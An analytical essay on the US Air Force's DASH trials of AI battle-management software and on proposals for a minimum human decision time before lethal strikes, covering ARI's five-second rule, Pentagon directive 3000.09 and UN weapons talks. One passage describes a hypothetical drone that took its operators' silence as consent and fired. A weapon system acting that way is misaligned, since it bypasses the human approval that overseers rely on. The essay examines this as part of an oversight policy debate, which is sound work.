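The US Air Force has tested officers, mainly to find out how much software could speed up their decisions. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), companies spend about two weeks in Las Vegas writing software for *battle managers*, the people who direct aircraft and assign them targets. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reports that each trial covers a single type of decision. Battle managers first work through a scenario with their usual tools, and the companies then build software to help with it.

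| Trial | Task | Published speed | Published quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and allowed | Average decision time fell seven-fold with software | Software errors "on par" with people's |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Choose a weapon for a target | Software took under 10 seconds | Software accuracy "on par" with people's |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plan a series of actions | Software took under a minute, people about 19 | Best software 97% valid, people 48% |

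Most of these figures come from Deb Henley, a public affairs officer for the wing that hosts the trials. Only the first trial's headline figure measures how long people took to decide. The other two compare how long software and people took to produce options, which somebody then had to approve.

Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the battle managers in DASH-1 worked first without the software and then with it, on similar but not identical scenarios, so they had already practised by the time they got it. The army's laser rangefinder tests in the 1970s had the same weakness. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole seven-fold difference, but how much it explains is unknown. Henley also does not give the decision times themselves, which matter because a drop from 70 seconds to 10 would leave much less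 room for judgement than one from 35 minutes to 5.

Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in DASH-2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds reading each solution would need almost 17 hours to get through one program's output.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports a more modest comparison, which Major General Robert Claude gave reporters. Software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while people wrote three in about 16 minutes, so the software was roughly 400 times faster per plan. But Claude said that not all of the software's plans would work and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. If an officer spent a minute checking each one, the software's plans would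 take about 61 seconds each, compared with 320 seconds for the human plans. The software would then be about five times faster, or six times if the human plans needed the same check.

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a bad plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. Finney, who commanded the host squadron, told DefenseScoop that the software gave some wrong answers because the Air Force had not given it weather data. A battle manager would have thought of the weather without being told, but one in a hurry might still approve the software's plan because it otherwise looks sensible.

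### 97 percent against 48

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best software's plans in DASH-3 showed "97% viability and tactical validity", while people took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their options were viable and valid. She defines neither term. The cloud example suggests that a plan failed if the weapon would not have worked, and the software in DASH-1 had to keep within limits such as the rules of engagement. It is not public whether a plan in DASH-3 could fail for endangering civilians.

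The Air Force itself graded the plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The published accounts do not name the graders or say whether they knew which plans came from software. They also do not give the number of battle managers or plans. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* adds only that the battle managers were a mix of officers and enlisted personnel, junior and senior, from the United States, Canada and Britain.

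If people wrote only 25 plans and 12 were valid, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 66 percent, still far below the software's 97 percent. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. The larger doubt is whether the comparison was fair, because the 97 percent is the best result from seven teams' software, while the 48 percent describes the people as a group. If seven equally good programs each wrote 30 plans, and each plan had an 80 percent chance of being valid, the highest-scoring program would typically get about 90 percent right.

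Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, gave Breaking Defense several more reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately given the battle managers problems outside their normal training, such as a drifting Navy ship and a strange electronic signal. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone got about 20 pages to read beforehand, and people forgot some of it under pressure. The company with the best program had reformatted all the data and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. Ohlund also said that writing such plans is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out, and that none of the programs was ready for operational use.

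The trial shows that well-prepared software can beat hurried people on unfamiliar problems with a lot to remember. This advantage matters because war produces such problems. The trial doesn't show that people are right only half the time when they have 19 minutes. Nobody was given 40 minutes, so it also can't show how people would have done with that long.

Even the reported speeds are not quite consistent. Ohlund said that software produced plans "in under one minute" and that it was up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods, but cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves 1.9 minutes. The two statements may refer to different problems or programs, but Henley does not explain the discrepancy.

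Henley also counts it as a success that participants trusted the software more as the trial went on. Greater trust is good only if they could still spot a bad plan. The organisers could have tested this by including some faulty plans and counting how many of them participants approved, much as Skitka and colleagues did with students, but the published accounts mention no such test.

The most recent trial, which Henley (2026) described in September in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, has produced no useful published figures. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Software recorded how each run went with and without the companies' tools, so the Air Force probably has timings it could publish. Ohlund wants future trials to use problems with no perfect answer, which would be more realistic but would make it harder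 to judge which answers were valid.

### Accuracy at different time limits

Psychologists who vary the time limit usually find a curve. Up to some minimum time, people do no better than guessing. Accuracy then rises quickly, slows down and levels off. For a choice between two answers, such as friend or enemy, a simple version is

$$p(t) = 0.5 + (c - 0.5)\left(1 - e^{-(t - t_0)/\tau}\right) \quad \text{for } t > t_0$$

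$p(t)$ is the share of right answers after time $t$, and $t_0$ is the minimum time. Accuracy improves more slowly when the constant $\tau$ is larger, and $c$ is the best accuracy possible with the available information. The three tasks below are invented.

| Task | 5 s | 10 s | 60 s | 5 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an aircraft's height from a clear display | 87% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Compare its track with the civil flight plans | 50% | 50% | 87% | 95% |
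| Read its height from a display with faulty data | 58% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

(The first task has $t_0$ = 2 seconds, $\tau$ = 2 seconds and $c$ = 0.98. The second has 10 seconds, 30 seconds and 0.95. The third is the same as the first, except that $c$ is 0.60.)

After five seconds, answers are fairly accurate on the first task but no better than chance on the second, which takes a full minute to reach the same accuracy. On the third task, more time hardly helps, as with the misaligned radar in the Flight 752 case. A better display, like the Navy's, mainly shortens $t_0$ and $\tau$, and training probably does too. An experiment can measure such a curve for a particular crew, display and task, but setting a minimum time also requires someone to decide how many wrong answers are acceptable.

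The Navy could use engagements recorded by its Aegis ships to measure how crews' accuracy changes with decision time. Researchers would replay the recordings to crews, stop some after 10 seconds and others after 30 or 90, and ask whether the contact was hostile. The recordings would need to include airliners and friendly jets as well as missiles, or a crew could score perfectly by calling every contact hostile. Artillery clearance would need a separate experiment with different people and much longer time limits.

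## Proposals for a minimum decision time, and the objections

The case for a legal minimum decision time starts from the premise that a person controls an attack only if they can judge whether it should go ahead. Judging takes time, so some intervals must be too short for anyone to do it, and a person who approves an attack within such an interval controls it only in name.

The philosopher Peter Asaro made an early version of this argument in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He argued that the laws of war already require human judgement, because somebody has to determine whether a target is military and whether attacking it would harm civilians out of proportion to its value. In his view, nobody may authorise a machine to start using lethal force without such a determination, and whoever makes it must have time to deliberate, though he did not give a figure in seconds.

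The argument shows that every task has some minimum time, but a law would need one figure for many tasks, and a minimum that holds for all of them has to come from the easiest. In the invented examples of how accuracy improves with time, an officer could start to read an aircraft's height after two seconds, but needed ten before comparing its track with civil flight plans gave better results than guessing. A two-second minimum would be true of both tasks, since nobody can do either in less, but an officer who took only two seconds over the flight plans would do no better than guessing.

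The argument also depends on the assumption that people judge an attack just before it happens. If they can judge it hours earlier, they may still have control even with a decision time of zero.

### Five seconds by law

The most specific proposal comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group. In 2026 it asked Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on "platforms", such as ships, aircraft and vehicles, when the attack is not time-critical.

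The proposal would not cover the interception of projectiles. It exempts active protection systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds. It also exempts weapons that shoot down artillery shells and mortar bombs within seconds of a radar detecting them, and "other inbound intercepts", without specifying which.

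Commanders could waive the five-second minimum when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. ARI compares this to existing notification rules for nuclear posture, cyber operations and covert action. It hopes the rule will require armed forces to justify removing people from a decision instead of keeping them in. It also wants suppliers to certify, before winning a contract, what data they trained a system on and where it is likely to fail.

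ARI supports the figure with three others. Two of them, three and seven seconds, come from the driving studies. The third, ten seconds, comes from research on telling friend from enemy in combat, where people were significantly worse at identifying others when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. ARI treats ten seconds as the point beyond which waiting longer has real disadvantages.

The research on late position updates is a good reason to send positions quickly, but it doesn't set an upper limit on deliberation. A late update makes the information older without giving anyone more time to think. A soldier whose map shows where friendly troops were ten seconds ago has the wrong picture, while an officer who takes ten seconds to decide can watch the map refresh the whole time.

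ARI also relies on the Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003, and says the operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. If ARI's figure is right, it counts against the proposed five-second minimum, because ARI also says that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process and override a recommendation, which makes the distinction between automatic and manual modes meaningless. ARI accepts that its minimum would not have solved the Patriot crew's problem, and claims only that it could make a solution possible.

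### The rule applied to past cases

One way to test the proposal is to ask what it would have changed in the mistaken shoot-downs that investigators have examined. An American law would not have bound Iran, so for Flight 752 the table assumes that Iran had a similar rule.

| Shoot-down | What the crew or the system took the aircraft for | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A fighter | Applies, but the captain already had far more than five seconds |
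| Tornado, Iraq, 2003 | A missile aimed at the crew's radar | Probably exempt |
| F/A-18, Iraq, 2003 | A ballistic missile | Probably exempt |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020 | A cruise missile | Probably exempt |
| F/A-18, Red Sea, 2024 | An anti-ship cruise missile | Probably exempt |

The rule would probably not have prevented any of them. In four of the five cases, the crew or the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, which the rule exempts. A crew has to identify the target to know whether it must wait, and these crews had misidentified it.

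Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) could fix this by exempting only weapons whose targets cannot be mistaken for aircraft carrying people. Trophy would qualify, because no such aircraft looks like an anti-tank rocket. Patriot and Aegis would then have to meet the five-second minimum or get a waiver. ARI cites both as proof that even fast systems leave a supervisor some time to intervene, but it puts that time in "the low single-digit seconds", which sounds like less than the five it wants to require.

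The rule would also do little to slow the approval of targets. The Israeli officer who recalled spending 20 seconds on each target in Gaza took four times the five-second minimum. The US Army's goal is a thousand decisions an hour. At five seconds each, these would take 83 minutes of work, so two officers could make them within the hour and still comply with the rule.

### A lawful rubber stamp

Those last examples suggest that a minimum could make matters worse. At present, an officer who approves a target after a glance can be accused of not thinking about it. If the law set a minimum, he could answer that he took the required time.

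ARI's own example shows the difficulty. A naval intelligence officer's computer reports, with 94 percent confidence, that an armed boat is closing on her ships. She has time to read the score but not to ask whether the radio emitter that the software linked to the boat is really on board, or whether the software was trained on boats of that kind. With five seconds she could read the score again, but she probably still could not check the emitter, and she would lawfully have approved the strike on the same evidence.

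ARI answers that time is necessary but not sufficient. Operators also need training, displays that show why the machine made its recommendation, and superiors who expect them to question it, but none of these helps an operator who has no time to use them. The five seconds are a minimum, and commanders could require more where civilians are numerous or the target is ambiguous. This reply is logically sound but less convincing as a prediction, because a headquarters that rewards its staff for the number of targets they approve is likely to treat the minimum as the normal time.

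A waiting period also doesn't require human approval. The drone in the Modern War Institute's hypothetical case gave its operators about fourteen seconds, treated the lack of a response as consent and fired. ARI intends its rule to make human approval the default, but a drone that waited five seconds and then fired without approval would have complied with the waiting period. A statute would need to prohibit firing when the operators don't respond.

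A rule setting a minimum decision time would also have to specify whether the waiting periods for different targets may overlap. Suppose the minimum is five seconds and a computer recommends attacks on 30 boats at once. If the periods overlap completely, the weapons can fire after five seconds, and one officer has had an average of a sixth of a second for each boat. If the periods must run one after another, the last attack waits two and a half minutes. Consecutive periods give the officer time to look at each boat, but they also put her in the most danger if she faces a real swarm.

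### When five seconds cost lives

The effect of a delay depends on the target. In five seconds, a truck moving at 15 metres a second covers 75 metres, and the crew of an aircraft overhead will usually still have it in view. A missile moving at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in that time. ARI's exemptions are meant for cases like the missile, and its waiver is meant for cases the exemptions miss.

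For other attacks, ARI quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a 2016 study of operational risk for the Center for a New American Security. Scharre argued that in many applications a person could stay in the loop without much delay, because they would only have to authorise targets, not steer the weapon. ARI adds that slow networks already delay many engagements, but concedes that a five-second wait would be a disadvantage against a Chinese or Russian system that fires at machine speed.

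Waiting can also save lives, depending on how much other traffic is in the sky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a five-second wait cuts the share of incoming missiles a defence stops from 95 to 90 percent, and cuts mistaken shots at friendly and civilian aircraft from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. In a month with 200 missiles and 100 such aircraft, the wait is a bad rule, because it lets ten more missiles through and saves one aircraft. In a month with 20 missiles and 1,000 aircraft, it is a good rule, because it lets one more missile through and saves ten aircraft.

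A waiver can deal with the first month, because it lets the commander drop the wait during a mass attack. But a waiver can only shorten the wait, and the five-second rule doesn't require a battery beside a busy airport to wait longer than five seconds.

A minimum decision time doesn't help when the operator and the weapon can't communicate. ARI considers jammed communications the strongest military case for autonomy, but also the situation in which mistakes are most dangerous, because nobody can stop the weapon. A drone that loses its signal must either abandon the attack or proceed on permission given earlier.

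### Deciding in advance

S. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes that commanders give such permission in an *advance control directive*, drawn up for an autonomous system before they send it out. They could take as long as necessary to write it. Devitt models it on the *advance care directive* in medicine, in which a patient specifies which treatments doctors may give if the patient later can't speak. She would use it for very slow operations, in which nobody could stay attentive throughout, as well as for very fast ones.

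Nathan Wood argues similarly for off-the-loop weapons with tight limits, treating such a weapon as an extension of its user's will. If he is right, a minimum decision time regulates the wrong moment.

The medical comparison is weak in one respect. A patient's directive applies to that patient, who accepts the risk of having foreseen the future badly. If a commander foresees it badly, the people harmed are mostly others, some of them civilians who never agreed to the risk. That is a reason to set narrower limits for the commander than for the patient.

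The limits also become outdated. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article on the national security law site Just Security, describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks in the area, or whether the commander who chose the formation would be responsible for what they hit.

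A little arithmetic shows how the risk grows. Suppose that vehicles which the weapon would mistake for its target enter the area at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour. The chance that at least one turns up while the weapon operates for $T$ hours is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

If one such vehicle appears every 50 hours on average, the chance is 0.5 percent for a weapon that operates for 15 minutes and 2 percent for one that operates for an hour. It is 16 percent over the nine hours that the Israeli Harpy NG can circle. Doubling the area roughly doubles the rate, which raises the nine-hour chance to 30 percent.

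So people who want to exercise control in advance also need a time limit, but theirs is a maximum on how long the weapon operates. They need to know the rate as well, which nobody could estimate for a town during a war.

This answers Wood and Devitt only in part. When a gun has two seconds to stop a shell, people can control it only through limits set in advance. But if a weapon circles for hours and still has a radio link, there is usually time to ask a person before it attacks, so the speed of war does not justify relying on an approval given hours earlier.

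### Short by nature or by order

A minimum decision time could work where the scarcity of time is what Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini call induced. If time is short because superiors want more targets, a law can give commanders more of it. It cannot do so where the scarcity is inherent, such as when a missile flies too fast to leave much time, but lawmakers can exempt the weapon, ban it, or require better radar and more training.

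Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) draws nearly the same line when it exempts engagements whose timing is "a function of physics, not doctrine". ARI arrived at its five-second minimum by asking how little time a person can manage with. But it then exempts the crews who have that little time, and applies the minimum to attacks with no natural deadline, where an officer could often have five minutes or an hour. If doctrine causes the shortage of time, there is no reason for the minimum to be so short.

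For Gaza, Amoroso and colleagues rely on press reports of a rise in output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. At that rate, even one officer working eight hours could have spent almost five minutes on each target. One anonymous source said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

A minimum time would leave that incentive in place. Amoroso and colleagues point to a second incentive, which is to avoid blame. An officer who wrongly overrules the computer is personally at fault, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the machine. An officer with this incentive might accept a recommendation as readily after five minutes as after five seconds. Amoroso and colleagues want armed forces to design systems around the people who use them, assign responsibility clearly along the chain of command, and train staff to resist automation bias. They would like a treaty to require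 these measures or, failing that, national doctrine and military manuals.

Using AI to detect nuclear launches also raises a legal question. It is unclear whether international law would excuse a government that fires back in the honest but mistaken belief that an attack is under way. Lawyers have discussed such mistakes mainly for cyberattacks, where there is usually more time to correct them.

Many real cases mix inherent and induced shortages of time. A crew facing what looks like a cruise missile may have only seconds to decide. That shortage is inherent for the crew, but their superiors may have induced it by leaving the airspace open to airliners or putting the battery next to a flight path. A headquarters can also easily present an induced shortage as an inherent one. A staff that wants a waiver can say that the target might move, which is often true.

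### Why the speed ratio gives no threshold

If the ratio of time available to time needed is below 1, it marks a real limit, but a higher ratio doesn't show that the person deciding had enough time to be right. The ratio therefore can't set the minimum decision time.

One way to improve the ratio is to stop counting the time that people actually take to decide, and count the time they would need to reach a chosen accuracy. A ratio below 1 would then mean that nobody could decide well enough in time. Using the same simple curve as before, the time needed for accuracy $p$ is

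$$t = t_0 + \tau \ln\frac{c - 0.5}{c - p}$$

with $t_0$, $\tau$ and $c$ as before. For the same three invented tasks, this gives:

| Accuracy required | Read an aircraft's height from a clear display | Compare its track with civil flight plans | Read its height from faulty data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 s | 43 s | Never |
| 90% | 6 s | 76 s | Never |
| 94% | 7 s | 124 s | Never |

A ship's crew with nine seconds to spare could read the height to the strictest of these standards but could not check the flight plans even to the loosest. The minimum ranges from four seconds to about two minutes, and in the last column no minimum would be long enough. Five seconds would be about right for reading heights.

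Even if measured numbers replaced the invented ones, somebody would still have to choose a row of the table. The choice depends on how bad it is to shoot down an airliner compared with losing a ship, and it may differ between weapons. With a measured curve, a legislator who picked five seconds would at least have to say which mistakes they were accepting.

### What American policy says about time

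The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It sets no minimum decision time, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A system must complete its attacks within the period and area that its commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. The directive also exempts some supervised weapons from its special review by senior officials if they defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that leave very little time to respond.

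The directive is closer to Devitt and Wood than to ARI, since its time limit applies to the weapon's operation and not to anyone's thinking. According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the department had deliberately left "appropriate" flexible because the right amount of judgement changes with the situation. The time available is one of the factors. ARI objects that an operator who merely scans a recommendation could satisfy this standard, which is hard to dispute when nobody has defined the standard.

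The policy may already have changed. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the latest. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, so the update was due by 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline.

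CSIS wants the new definitions to cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the explosive. It argues that this software is a weapon system in its own right. This would matter for any rule about decision time. ARI counts its five seconds from when the recommendation appears, after the software has narrowed thousands of possible targets to one. An officer can use that time to reject the target, but will not see the targets the software passed over or why it did so.

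Other parts of American doctrine are moving away from approval of each attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and suggests that "the speed of future warfare" and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous ones. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but contains none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts may be accurate, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine is about the future.

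### The weapons convention talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, which ran into early Saturday the 21st. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of that year.

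Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference ended without a binding treaty but gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly in October.

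Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. Brazil and six other countries had proposed formal treaty negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so the objectors could block them.

The states agree more on content than on legal form. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the experts had agreed before the conference on elements of a possible instrument but had left open whether it would be legally binding. Their 2023 report calls on states to limit the types of target a system can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and to train operators properly. As in the American directive, the time limit is a maximum on how long the weapon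 operates. If the new instrument follows that report, a state could comply by keeping its weapons' missions short, however quickly its officers approved them.

A single minimum number of seconds is also hard to reconcile with the experts' more recent phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". A state could still propose one before 2028, but any of the convention's 128 parties could block it.
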